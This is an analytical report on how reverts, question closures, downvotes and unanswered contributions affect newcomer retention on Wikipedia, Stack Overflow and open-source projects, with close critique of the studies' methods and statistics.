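# Harsh first responses and newcomer retention in Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and open-source projects

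## What a first response is and how retention is measured

Wikipedia, the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and most open-source software projects are open collaborations, in which volunteers do much of the work and strangers can contribute without applying. Experienced volunteers eventually stop, so these projects depend on newcomers, but most newcomers do not come back. A newcomer is someone making their first contribution or one of their first few.

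A common explanation for why newcomers leave is that they give up after someone removes their edit, closes their question or criticizes their code. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) argued that the methods Wikipedia's editors had adopted to control quality were driving off newcomers the encyclopedia needed. Similarly, the Chinese technology site Huxiu wrote in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) that Stack Overflow users closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions, and that AI chatbots then took most of the remaining traffic.

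A first response is how the community first treats a newcomer's contribution, whether by accepting, rejecting, commenting on, voting on or ignoring it. Retention is the share of newcomers who contribute again within a stated period.

### How each community receives a first contribution

On Wikipedia, a newcomer's edit is visible to every reader as soon as it is saved, and other editors may or may not review it afterwards. They can reject it in two ways, which Halfaker and colleagues counted separately. An editor can revert the edit, which removes the newcomer's work by restoring the page to an earlier state. Or an administrator can delete the whole article, which often happens to articles that newcomers start themselves. Software does much of this work. In 2012 ClueBot NG, a program that automatically finds and reverts vandalism, had a median reaction time of five seconds. Human patrollers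 can use Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits for them to approve or reject with one click each. By custom, an editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's talk page, where the person who reverted is supposed to answer.

Stack Overflow also publishes a question before other users review it. They can then vote it up or down, ask for details in a comment, answer it, or vote to close it. Three votes close a question on Stack Overflow, according to a guide on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where users discuss the network's rules. A closed question shows the reason it was closed and takes no new answers, but users can still comment, vote and edit, according to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean if a question is closed or obsolete?*, which covers the company's workplace product. The main reasons listed in Stack Overflow's *How do I use the Reopen votes queue?* include that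 the question duplicates an older one, lacks detail or needs a narrower focus. The asker can then edit the question and send it to reviewers, who vote to reopen it or leave it closed.

Stack Overflow's regulars distinguish sharply between downvoting a question and closing it, though a newcomer may not see much difference. In early 2026 the company proposed moving away from closure, which it said caused friction for askers and for the volunteers who sort questions. In the highest-voted reply, a user objected that the company had confused the two tools. According to the reply, a downvote ranks a question for other readers, while closure signals to the asker that people cannot or should not answer the question on the site until the asker has changed it substantially. The objection reflects a view of the site's main purpose that also appears in the guide for askers on Meta Stack Overflow, which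 puts compiling a library ahead of helping the person who asks.

Research from the 2010s describes a much busier Stack Overflow than today's. Programmers posted 207,000 questions there in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, by Huxiu's count. The rules have also changed. In late 2025 Stack Overflow (2025) let all users vote, where they had previously needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down. On February 19, 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) began letting everyone ask for opinions and recommendations, which had been a standard reason for closing a question. The company had announced that it was moving away from closing questions when it announced a redesigned test version of the site, which it later retired after criticism, according to Briefly's *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism*.

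Open-source projects review contributions before publishing them. A newcomer copies the code, changes the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project. The change enters the project only when a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes, merges it. The maintainer may first comment line by line or ask for tests or a different approach, and the newcomer may revise several times before the maintainer decides. So the first response is often a request for more work, and it may not be clear until weeks later whether it amounts to a rejection.

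Because of this difference in order, silence has a different effect in each place. If nobody reacts, a Wikipedia edit stays in the encyclopedia, and a Stack Overflow question stays visible but unanswered. A pull request that nobody reacts to never becomes part of the software, so it is in effect rejected, even though nobody decided to reject it.

### What "harsh" covers

People may mean any of four things when they call a first response harsh, and a community can change one of them without changing the others.

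The verdict is the decision whether to keep the contribution. A rejection can be polite, as when a maintainer thanks a newcomer for a clean, well-tested patch but declines it because the project is about to drop the feature it repairs.

A first response can be harsh even when it accepts the newcomer's work. For example, a maintainer might merge a newcomer's fix and add that any competent programmer would have found the bug in five minutes. A researcher who counts merged pull requests would record this response as a success, while one who codes the tone of comments would record it as an insult.

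Some newcomers get no reply at all, even though nobody has judged their work or been rude to them. For example, a newcomer may post a clear question and a week later have no vote, comment or answer. Wikipedia gives each new account a volunteer mentor to whom the newcomer can write. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) found that 26.2% of 42,316 questions to mentors never got a reply.

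Finally, first responses differ in how they are delivered. A person may write to the newcomer, or the newcomer may get a template message, a prewritten notice sent to many people, often through a tool or bot. For example, a newcomer to Wikipedia adds a true sentence without a source, a patroller reverts it with a click, and the software posts a standard vandalism warning on the newcomer's talk page. The warning may be polite but still misdescribe what the newcomer did. On Stack Overflow, the banner over a closed question serves a similar purpose. TylerH, a long-standing user there, complained that these banners are "always generic" and added that people who close questions avoid identifying themselves because doing so often leads to harassment. TylerH suggested an anonymous comment written for the particular question, which would stay closed.

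The four often occur together, which makes them hard to study separately, but there is some variation. Twinkle and Huggle are both tools for reverting edits quickly, but Halfaker and colleagues found that when reverted newcomers opened a discussion on the talk page, Twinkle users answered 53% of the time and Huggle users 7%. A study that only compares reverted newcomers with everyone else groups these newcomers together.

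### Measuring who stays

Retention figures depend heavily on when the researcher measures them. For example, a researcher could apply three different rules to the same hypothetical group of 1,000 people who have each just made a first edit to Wikipedia.

| Rule for counting a person as retained | People who meet it | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Edits again within 14 days | 220 | 22% |
| Edits at least once between two and six months later | 120 | 12% |
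| Edits at least once in the twelfth month | 30 | 3% |

Someone who edits Wikipedia daily for a week and then stops counts as retained only under the 14-day rule, while someone who stays away for ten weeks and then returns for a month counts only under the two-month rule. The later figures therefore describe partly different people from the early one.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Among newcomers who had asked a mentor a question, Zhou and colleagues found that 21–23% edited an article in the first month, under 10% in the second and about 3% in the twelfth. Retention figures also depend on how long the window is, not just how late it starts. Of those who got a reply, 9.0% edited between days 15 and 28, and 9.2% between days 181 and 365. The later window is thirteen times as long, so the similar figures do not mean that activity held steady.

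Studies that require activity after a set delay call the result survival. Halfaker and colleagues counted editors as surviving if they edited at least two months after their first session, and ignored anyone who reappeared only after six months. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts new editors as retained if they make an edit 60 days after their first. The "classic" measure on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of the organisation behind Wikipedia, covers only people who made at least five edits in the month they joined, and is based on whether they were active the month after. It therefore excludes anyone who made one edit, was reverted and left.

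In *Same Project, Different Start*, a study of open-source contributors, Ouf and Guizani (2026) count a contributor as gone after more than five consecutive months without activity. By that rule, newcomers who had joined a project on their own stayed for a median of 4.8 months. But the sample includes only people with three or more commits (saved changes to the code), and they cite earlier work in which half of all contributors contributed only once. Including such people would bring the median stay close to zero.

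Researchers also have to decide what counts as activity. Wikimedia's standard activity counts include edits that others later revert or delete, so a person who opens an account, vandalises a dozen pages and gets blocked counts as an active editor for that month. A contributor to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator traced this to a 2013 rationale that the organisation wanted monthly figures that would not change when somebody later deleted a page. That is reasonable for a public statistic, but it makes the counts less useful for measuring whether constructive editors stay.

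The choice of when to start counting can reverse a result. Zhou and colleagues compared newcomers who got a mentor's reply with newcomers who did not, over the 14 days after the reply. The unanswered newcomers had no reply to count from. Counting from their question made the answered group look 8.1 percentage points (pp) less likely to edit, while counting from 19.2 hours after the question made it look 3.7 pp more likely. Newcomers edit most in the hours just after they ask, and the earlier start includes those hours for the unanswered group. The researchers settled on giving each unanswered newcomer a delay drawn at random from the real reply times, which produced a difference of 1.8 pp in favour of a reply. When they instead counted from the question for both groups, the difference was 0.9 pp and no longer distinguishable from zero. Studies of reverts face the same choice, since a bot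 may revert an edit in seconds and a human may take days.

On every measure of retention, most newcomers leave whatever the community does. In the Wikipedia study, 78% of newcomers who received a mentor's reply made no article edit in the next two weeks. Many presumably came to fix one error or ask one question, and did so. Events outside a community also affect its retention. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research by Junlei Du and colleagues on seven communities in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs. On the sites where AI gives the best answers, one-year retention of newcomers dropped by nearly half after ChatGPT became available, while the core of regulars barely changed. A moderator who had introduced a new welcome message that month might have wrongly blamed it for the drop.

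When few newcomers stay in any case, a large relative difference in retention can also amount to a small number of people. Suppose a community rejects 200 of 1,000 newcomers, and that after two months 12% of the accepted newcomers are active, against 6% of the rejected. Rejected newcomers are then half as likely to stay. Of the 200, 12 stayed, and 24 would have stayed at the higher rate. So even if rejection caused the entire gap, the community lost 12 people to it, and the other 176 who left after a rejection would have left anyway. Keeping those 12 would still raise the number of active newcomers from 108 to 120, an increase of about a ninth, which may be worth considerable effort for a project short of volunteers.

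### The argument in seven premises

The claim that harsh first responses drive away people a community needs, and that alignment forums should learn from this, depends on seven premises. Evidence for one premise is often weak evidence for the next.

1. Communities often reject newcomers' contributions. This is a matter of counting, though the answer depends on whether vandals and spammers are in the count.

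2. Newcomers who meet rejection leave more often than newcomers who do not. Here the two groups need the same window and the same definition of activity.

3. Rejection causes the extra departures. The alternative is a selection effect, a gap that arises because different people ended up in the two groups: those who write careless first edits may be those who never meant to stay.

4. The manner of the response matters as well as the verdict. If only the verdict counts, kinder wording will keep nobody, and a community can retain more newcomers only by accepting more of their work.

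5. Some of those who leave were worth keeping. Halfaker and colleagues raised the opposite possibility themselves. If later arrivals were less devoted and less productive than the early enthusiasts, a rising rate of rejection would be a sign of health. To address it they asked who was a good-faith newcomer, someone trying to help whether or not the contribution was usable.

6. A better response would keep them. This does not follow from the harm. The newcomer may have wanted to make only one contribution, or the help may not fit the need: Zhou and colleagues found no detectable benefit from a mentor's reply for newcomers who did not know what to work on. Reviewers' time is limited as well, and an hour spent on a careful explanation is an hour away from other work.

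7. Alignment forums are similar enough for the findings to carry over. These are online forums, such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people propose and criticise ideas for making AI systems safe. A first post there may be a long argument about an unsettled question, with no test suite to run and often no agreed source to check it against. Readers can vote it down, dispute it at length or pass over it, and it may be harder for the newcomer to tell whether they have rejected the post, the idea or the person who wrote it.

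## Reverted edits on Wikipedia

By 2010, about one in ten edits to English Wikipedia were being reverted. Many of these reverts removed vandalism, but Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, counted nearly 900,000 reverts in 2009 that removed someone else's work and had no vandalism label. They knew of no earlier study that had measured what people did after a revert. Halfaker then led a 2012 study of Wikipedia's rise and decline that focused on newcomers.

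### What editors did after a revert

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl sampled 400,000 edits by registered users from a January 2010 copy of English Wikipedia. Other editors had reverted half of them. The researchers excluded reverts of vandalism and took only one edit per person so that a few active people could not skew the results. They compared each person's activity in the week before the edit with their activity in each of the four weeks after it.

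In the first week, unreverted editors became more active by about 0.3 standard deviations (measured against how much each person's own activity varied from day to day), while reverted editors became less active by about 0.1. Most of the gap had disappeared by the second week. It closed completely when the reverter was anonymous, but some of it remained after four weeks when the reverter had a registered account. The researchers suggested that people take a rejection less seriously when it comes from someone who looks like an outsider.

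Part of the lasting gap came from people who stopped editing altogether. The researchers counted an editor as surviving if they were still editing at least eight weeks after the sampled edit. They used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of survival (the number of editors who stay divided by the number who leave) changed with a revert when other characteristics stayed the same. The coefficient for a revert was −0.681, which corresponds to roughly halving those odds. For example, if 60 of every 100 unreverted editors were still editing after eight weeks, about 43 of every 100 similar reverted editors would be. Reverted editors who stayed also made fewer edits over the four weeks than unreverted editors who stayed.

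The drop was larger for newcomers. People in their first month of editing took more than four weeks to return to the activity level of unreverted newcomers, while people with over a year's experience took less than two weeks. Newcomers were also more likely than experienced editors to leave for good after a revert.

The drop also depended on who did the reverting. Activity recovered within two weeks when the reverter was a newcomer, but it had not recovered after four weeks when the reverter was a veteran, and people reverted by veterans were less likely to keep editing. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl thought veterans might be worse at keeping the people they revert motivated, but also that they may be better at recognizing unconstructive editors and chasing them away. If the second explanation is right, the difference is partly a selection effect. The researchers advised having somebody contact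 reverted newcomers personally and keeping "the more curmudgeonly old-timers" away from them. The Teahouse, a help forum for newcomers that opened the following year, takes a similar approach.

The activity figures describe early editors better than people making their first edit, who have no activity from the week before to compare with their activity afterward. The "newcomers" are people in their first month, and some had already made many edits before being reverted.

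### Whether reverts improved the work of those who stayed

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl also found, in a less often quoted result, that reverted editors who stayed did better work afterwards. Other editors reverted about 11% of their contributions before the sampled edit. Afterwards that share was about 4 percentage points lower, a reduction of more than a third. Editors whose sampled edit was not reverted were reverted more often as the weeks passed.

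Some of this was caution. Compared with unreverted editors, reverted editors reduced the size of their edits by 75 to 100 words more, and from the second week they were also less inclined to remove long-standing text. Small, safe edits attract fewer reverts, so a lower revert rate does not necessarily mean better work.

To get around this, the researchers multiplied the number of words an editor added by the number of later revisions in which those words survived. A ten-word sentence that lasts through 20 further revisions scores 200. On this measure, reverted editors gained more per day than unreverted editors in all four weeks, and the average gain remained positive when the researchers included people who had quit. They concluded that reverts drove some people away but did Wikipedia more good than harm.

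However, regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, could produce the same result even if no one learned anything. Suppose other editors normally revert one in ten of a woman's edits. One week she argues with them about when a football club was founded, and they revert four in ten. A researcher who samples reverted edits is more likely to pick one of her edits from that week than from a quiet one. The next week she edits other articles, the rate returns to one in ten, and she appears to have improved greatly. Her count of lasting words would also rise sharply, because her opponents had deleted most of what she wrote during the argument.

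To avoid this, the researchers left the sampled revert out of the earlier week when they measured revert rates. But two people who disagree may revert each other several times in an afternoon, and the other reverts from the same argument would still count in the earlier week.

Two of Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl's results fit regression to the mean well. First, unreverted editors got worse. Learning from reverts would not explain that, but it would be expected if the sampling tended to catch these editors in an unusually good week. The researchers also describe leaving out the sampled edit only for the reverted group. If they kept it in for the unreverted group, every editor there started with one guaranteed success. Second, the editors who had been most productive before a revert gained least after it (an interaction coefficient of −0.412). The researchers took this to mean that productive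 editors had less to learn, but editors whose productive week was partly luck would also tend to fall back.

The revert rates are also hard to interpret because they exclude people who stopped editing. If the people who left were those who would have repeated their mistakes, the remaining editors would seem to have learned even if they hadn't.

Some reverted editors presumably did learn. Someone who finds out that claims on Wikipedia need sources may well add one next time. But the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning, and I would not rely on its conclusion that reverts increase the total amount of lasting work.

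 The finding on survival does not have this problem, because it involves no comparison with the week before.

### Good-faith newcomers in 2006 and 2007

The survival finding could still reflect a selection effect. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl excluded reverts of vandalism but did not measure what kind of editor each person was. Halfaker and colleagues acknowledged this in 2012 and addressed it by judging newcomers by hand.

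Five raters, two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers, read the first editing sessions of 100 newcomers sampled from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The software hid the dates so the raters could not be stricter with recent arrivals. They sorted newcomers into four categories: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who were trying to help but made unproductive edits, and people who made valuable edits. The last two categories are the good-faith newcomers. The raters often disagreed about the exact category, but 93.6% of ratings agreed with the group on whether the newcomer was trying to help.

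The number of active editors on Wikipedia began to fall in 2007. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers with at least one reverted edit in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. A further influx of vandals does not explain the decline in active editors, because the share of newcomers acting in good faith fell earlier, from 92.2% in the first half of 2005 to 79.8% in the first half of 2006, and then stayed fairly steady.

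The early 2006 percentages match a group of 82 newcomers, of whom 5 were reverted and 21 survived. Those from a year later match a group of 77, of whom 14 were reverted and 9 survived. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 13.9 pp fall in survival runs from about 2 pp to 26 pp. The fall is probably real, since survival stayed low in later years, but its size in that year is uncertain.

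Halfaker and colleagues then tested whether the newcomers whose edits were rejected were the ones who left. They ran the same logistic regression on a random sample of all newcomers and on the good-faith newcomers from every half-year.

| Characteristic | Coefficient, all newcomers (100,000) | Coefficient, good-faith newcomers (1,708) | Odds of survival multiplied by (good-faith) |
|---|---|---|---|
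| Reverted in first session | −0.68 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| Reverted with a tool (on top of the row above) | −0.67 | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| Work deleted in first session | −1.45 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| Received a message within two months | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.97 |
| More edits in first session | 0.18 | 0.24 | depends on number |
| Started in a later year | −0.40 | −0.59 | depends on year |

The revert coefficient is smaller for good-faith newcomers than for newcomers in general. This would be expected if vandals, who get reverted and leave, explained some of the general association between reverts and leaving. Vandals cannot explain all of it, because the association remains among good-faith newcomers.

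A coefficient of −0.50 would lower a good-faith newcomer's chance of surviving from the early 2006 rate of 25.6% to about 17%, or from the 2007 rate of 11.7% to about 7%. If reverts caused the whole difference, then out of 100 reverted good-faith newcomers in early 2006, about 8 left because of the revert and 74 would have left anyway. The 17% figure is also quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 23%.

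The coefficient for tools is much larger, at −2.16. Together with the ordinary penalty for a revert, it would reduce a 25.6% chance of surviving to about 2%. But its standard error is 1.086, so the 95% interval runs from −4.29 to −0.03, and the extra harm from a tool could be anything from almost nothing to near-certain departure. The estimate for all newcomers is far more precise, at −0.67 with a standard error of 0.062, but unlike the first, it includes the vandals the tools are meant to catch.

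Newcomers who received a message from another editor were more likely to keep editing, but staying may have led to the messages. Halfaker and colleagues counted any message sent in the two months after a newcomer's first editing session, and someone who edits for two months gives others more reasons to write than someone who leaves on the first day.

Halfaker and colleagues suspected that the tools did harm because they were impersonal. By 2010, 40% of reverted good-faith newcomers had been reverted through a tool, up from none in 2006. By mid-2008, tools also sent 75% of new users their first message, which was often a warning. Wikipedia researchers later tested reworded warnings in an experiment.

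People who used the fastest tools also answered reverted newcomers less often. Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% for people who reverted by hand in 2010. Another 918 users tried to start discussions after a bot reverted them, 2,250 times in all, but none of the major bots could reply. So newcomers who followed Wikipedia's advice to discuss a revert often got no answer. Halfaker and colleagues did not test whether these newcomers were more likely to leave.

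### How much of the fall reverts can explain

Halfaker and colleagues concluded that rising rejection had caused at least part of the decline in retention. They did not calculate how much, but their figures allow a rough check.

Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who were reverted in their first session rose by 12.1 percentage points, and overall survival fell by 13.9 points. If the additional reverted newcomers would otherwise have survived at the 2006 rate of 25.6%, and none of them stayed after the revert, overall survival would have fallen by about 3 points (12.1% of 25.6). Even under these assumptions, the increase in first-session reverts explains less than a quarter of the actual fall.

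The share is smaller under the more realistic assumption that a revert lowers a newcomer's chance of surviving by about 8 pp, based on the coefficient of −0.50, instead of the full 25.6 pp. The additional reverts would then have reduced overall survival by about 1 pp. If a tool had made all of them and the estimated tool penalty were correct, the reduction would be nearly 3 pp.

Survival also fell among newcomers who were not reverted. In early 2007, 81.8% of good-faith newcomers got through their first session without a revert. At most 14.3% of this group survived, even if it included all of that year's survivors. A year earlier, at least 20.8% of unreverted newcomers survived, even if every reverted newcomer stayed. These limits come from the same small samples, but they don't depend on any assumption about how reverts affect people. In the regression by Halfaker and colleagues, newcomers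 who started later were also less likely to survive, even after controlling for reverts, deletions and tools.

The calculation covers only full reverts in a newcomer's first session. It leaves out several other ways in which rejection could have reduced survival:

- Deletion of a newcomer's work had a larger coefficient than an ordinary revert, and an earlier study found that Wikipedia deleted new articles at a substantially higher rate after its co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors in 2006 to put quality before quantity.
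- Some newcomers met their first revert in a later session, or lost part of an edit in a way that the researchers' method did not detect.
- Some received warnings that did not accompany a revert.
- Some may have left after seeing how editors treated other people, or after finding that the rules had become too complicated.

Reverts leave about 10.8 percentage points of the fall unexplained. For deletions to explain the rest in the same way, they would have had to affect an additional 42% of good-faith newcomers within a year and drive all of them away. The indirect effects are harder to put an upper limit on, because a community that reverts more may also become less welcoming to everyone.

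Other explanations don't involve rejection. As Wikipedia became famous, it may have attracted more people who wanted to correct one date and fewer who wanted to build an encyclopedia. The raters would have counted both as good-faith newcomers, because they judged whether newcomers were trying to help, not how much they intended to do. Wikipedia also had fewer obvious gaps left to fill. Newcomers in 2009 were editing articles about four times as long as those edited by newcomers in 2004, and a longer article may offer fewer easy things to add. Halfaker and colleagues doubted that Wikipedia was nearly finished, since its editors had rated only 0.362% of articles as "good". But an article can fall well short of that standard and still give a beginner little to do.

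### The same pattern on other wikis

Comparing communities that grew at different times can test these explanations. In *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the 2012 analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, now better known as Fandom. These wikis mostly cover games, television series and similar subjects. The researchers sampled 769 of the largest, which were active between 2002 and 2010, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018).

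The average wiki grew for three or four years and then lost active editors. As the wikis aged, their users reverted newcomers more often and fewer newcomers stayed. Reverted newcomers were less likely to keep editing, and the coefficient was very close to the −0.68 that Halfaker and colleagues had found for all newcomers on Wikipedia. The result held when the researchers gave every wiki equal weight, so a few large communities don't account for it.

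The Wikia communities started in different years, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues could separate a wiki's age from the calendar date. The communities declined at similar ages but on different dates. This makes it less likely that English Wikipedia lost editors because of Facebook or smartphones, which were spreading when its decline began.

The replication could not test the most important refinements of the original. The researchers did not separate good-faith newcomers from vandals, partly because many of the wikis covered unfamiliar subjects or used languages they could not read. They had no data on deleted pages. Bots reverted too few newcomers for a clear result, and semi-automatic tools like Huggle were rare or impossible to detect. The researchers also warned against drawing causal conclusions. The study shows that the association between reverts and departures is common, but selection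 effects are as much a problem for it as for the first column of the table above.

It gives another reason to doubt that reverts were the main cause of decline. Users of the Wikia wikis rejected newcomers much less often than Wikipedia's editors did, yet their communities rose and declined in a similar way.

Benjamin Mako Hill, who co-wrote the replication, has continued this research. According to the University of Washington (2025), his team has studied sites ranging from Wikipedia editions to rock-climbing and software communities. Successful sites typically grew steeply for five to seven years, after which the amount of new content gradually declined. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper run by Wikipedia volunteers, reported in an article on this research that most of Wikipedia's large language editions were losing contributors.

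Hill thinks communities decline because they become less open to newcomers, not because newcomers stop arriving, according to a talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. This is compatible with the calculation above if "less open" covers more than reverts. A community can also close itself off by locking pages, adding rules or leaving decisions to people who already know each other. In that case, a project that became gentler with reverts but changed nothing else would recover only a small part of what it had lost.

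### Wikipedia's editors since 2007

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in March 2007, when 56,400 people made at least five edits, according to Halfaker and colleagues. Wikimedia's own figure for the peak was 54,510, and the number fell to about 40,000 within about two years, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. In May 2026, Wikipedia's statistics page listed 37,167 people with more than five edits in the last month. The thresholds differ slightly, but the number of active editors is about a third below its peak, and most of the loss happened soon after 2007.

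*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center review of the site's statistics, reported that more than 600,000 registered users across all languages had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. About 270,000 of them (45%) were on English Wikipedia, where only about one in seven made enough edits to count as an active editor.

The recent figures for new editors cover all Wikimedia projects, including Wikipedia in every language, the image library Commons and the database Wikidata. New active editors fell by 20% between 2019 and 2024, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025). The cause seems to differ from that of the earlier decline. In the foundation's *Investigate the decline in user registrations*, an analyst named a fall in new accounts since about 2021 as the main reason. *Wikipedia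 at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, reports that registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025.

Someone who never opens an account has not usually had an edit reverted, so treating newcomers better would do little directly about this part of the shortage. But if it led more newcomers to stay, each new arrival would be more valuable. The number of new active editors rose slightly in mid-2025, but the growth came from Wikidata and Commons. In July there were 2,113 more than a year earlier. Those two projects gained 2,125, so the other projects, including all the Wikipedias, had 12 fewer between them.

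## Closed, downvoted and unanswered questions on Stack Overflow

A rejected question on Stack Overflow usually stays visible, with its negative score and a notice that users have closed it, whereas a reverted edit disappears from the Wikipedia article. The people who vote to close questions are mostly ordinary users with a high reputation, which they earn when others vote for their posts or accept their answers. They do not need to know the subject. In *Make the Right / Positive Things Easier to Do than Wrong / Negative Things* (2018), a critic argued that people should have to answer at least one question on a topic before voting to close others on it. The critic also suspected that some users just copied earlier votes, and wanted the site to hide them.

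When a question is closed as a duplicate, the closure notice links to the older question, so the asker may get a solution along with the rejection. After other closures, the asker usually has to rewrite the question.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, received a negative score without explanation or got no response. This estimate, which PPC Land takes from Wikipedia's article on Stack Overflow, therefore includes posts that were ignored as well as those that were rejected.

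### The company's admission and the regulars' reply

In 2018 Stack Overflow wrote on its blog that too many people experienced the site as "a hostile or elitist place", especially newer programmers, women and people of color. Newcomers got unexplained downvotes, and sarcastic comments when they didn't say what they had tried. Regulars scolded people for answering weak questions, saying it encouraged more of them. The company mostly blamed itself, because it had trained regulars to point out mistakes without teaching newcomers how to avoid them, and had given the problem "roughly zero resources". It based these claims on user feedback rather than retention figures.

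In 2012, Stack Overflow's co-founder Joel Spolsky warned that old-timers who snorted at beginners' mistakes would make the site feel unfriendly and endanger its supply of new members, as Bornfeld and Rafaeli (2019) recount in *When Interaction is Valuable*.

Many regulars reply that closure protects a library of reusable answers. Suppose 50 beginners ask why adding 0.1 and 0.2 on a computer does not give exactly 0.3. If users answer each question separately, the good explanations end up scattered across 50 pages, and a correction to one page does not reach the others. If users instead close 49 as duplicates, everyone who searches for the problem can find the same page, with the best answers at the top. Far more people read an answer than ask for it, so a regular may reasonably put the readers first. Some regulars also complain of "help vampires", people who post questions they could resolve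 themselves with a little effort.

The company and the regulars disagree less than it seems. Most of the company's examples concern the manner of the response, such as sarcasm and unexplained downvotes, while the regulars are defending the judgment that a question doesn't belong on the site. But if closure itself drives newcomers away, people who defend the site as a library need to take that loss into account.

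### After a closed or downvoted question

Jon Ericson, who worked for Stack Overflow, tried to measure what brings askers back. He took 62,140 people who had asked their first question in 2018 and had never answered one, and counted how many more questions each asked within 28 days. He then fitted a linear regression to estimate how much that number changes with each kind of response when the other kinds stay the same. The model predicts about 25 follow-up questions per 100 askers whose first question got no response.

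| Response to the first question | Change in follow-up questions per 100 askers |
|---|---|
| Each answer | +10.4 |
| Each comment by another user | +2.7 |
| Each edit by another user | +3.7 |
| Each upvote | +0.6 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Each downvote | −5.1 |
| Closure | −9.3 |
| Deletion | +21.0 |
| Friendlier comments (per point of sentiment score) | +1.4 (indistinguishable from zero) |

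For example, the model predicts about 41 follow-up questions from 100 askers who each got one answer and two comments. It predicts about 11 from 100 askers who each got two comments, two downvotes, a closure and no answer. The missing answer, the closure and the downvotes each account for about a third of the difference.

The model compares closed and open questions with the same number of answers, so the −9.3 excludes the effect of any answers lost to closure. Ericson suggested that this loss of answers is why closure discourages askers. Where closure prevents one answer, the two effects together amount to about 20 fewer follow-up questions per 100 askers.

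The large positive figure for deletion shows a problem with counting follow-up questions. Ericson did not separate people who deleted their own question from people whose question others deleted. Someone whose question is closed may delete it, rewrite it and repost it, which counts as a follow-up even though they are still trying to solve the first problem. He also did not separate duplicates from other closures, although an asker who finds a solution in the linked question has less reason to ask again.

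All eight variables together explain only 1.8% of the variation in how many questions people went on to ask, so the response to a question is a poor predictor of whether a particular asker will return. The response could still have a substantial effect. Suppose users close the questions of one newcomer in ten, and closure cuts the share who ask again from 30% to 20%. Among newcomers whose questions were closed, closure would keep away a third of those who would otherwise have come back, yet it would explain less than 0.5% of the variation in which newcomers returned.

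In 2017, a user of Raspberry Pi Stack Exchange, a sister site for owners of a small, cheap computer, counted how many people asked a second question after different responses to their first. This smaller tally seems to show that closing a first question has little effect on whether the person asks another.

| First question | Share who asked another |
|---|---|
| Got an answer | 24.5% |
| Got no answer | 15.4% |
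| Stayed open | 22.6% |
| Closed | 21.1% |
| Positive score | 24.7% |
| Score of zero | 18.9% |
| Negative score | 19.9% |

In the Raspberry Pi tally, askers with a closed question were 1.5 percentage points less likely to return, a relative drop of about 7%. In Ericson's model, closure removes 9.3 follow-up questions per 100 askers, about a quarter of the average of 39. The different measures could explain much of this gap. Ericson stopped counting after four weeks, while the Raspberry Pi tally has no time limit, so someone who first came back three months after a closure would count as lost in Ericson's data and retained in the tally. Ericson also counted questions instead of people, which gives a lot of weight to a few heavy users, such as one who posted around 50 follow-ups in the four weeks.

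The tally also has no controls. Users can answer a question before others close it, and getting an answer is associated with a much larger difference in return rates than having a question closed. If closed questions on the Raspberry Pi site were answered about 16 percentage points less often than open ones, that difference alone would account for the whole 1.5-point gap in return rates. The tally also omits the size of each group, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

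The two sources report opposite results for downvotes. Ericson found that downvotes were associated with fewer follow-up questions, while Raspberry Pi askers whose questions had a negative score returned slightly more often than those whose questions scored zero. Many questions with a score of zero presumably got little attention. People who downvote a question have at least read it, and some readers may also have commented or answered. Ericson's model removes this advantage by comparing questions with equal numbers of comments and answers. The Raspberry Pi result is therefore weak evidence that downvotes do no harm, though it suggests that being ignored can be as bad.

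### Whether an answer brings people back

In the Raspberry Pi tally, the largest gap between opposite responses is 9.1 percentage points, between askers who got an answer and those who did not. Speed may matter too. In *User Churn in Focused Question Answering Sites*, Pudipeddi, Akoglu and Tong (2014) studied Stack Overflow's first four years, when 91.3% of questions got an answer and the median wait was 16 minutes. They counted users as gone after six months without a post. Users who left had waited longer for a first answer than those who stayed, and the difference was largest after the first post.

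But getting an answer does not necessarily make askers more likely to answer other people's questions. In *Q&A*, Miura (2024) examined the first questions of 1.6 million people who had registered between 2015 and 2019, and checked whether they answered someone else's question in the following week. Of those who got no answer within 24 hours, 2.9% did. Those who got an answer were 0.17 percentage points less likely to do so, after controlling for features of the question and when it was posted.

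This average combines opposite results for two groups of askers. Those who marked an answer as accepted, the site's way of showing that it solved the problem, were 0.84 pp more likely to help others than askers who got no answer. Those who got answers but accepted none were about 1 pp less likely to help than askers who got no answer. Miura concluded that people help others when they are satisfied with the help they received.

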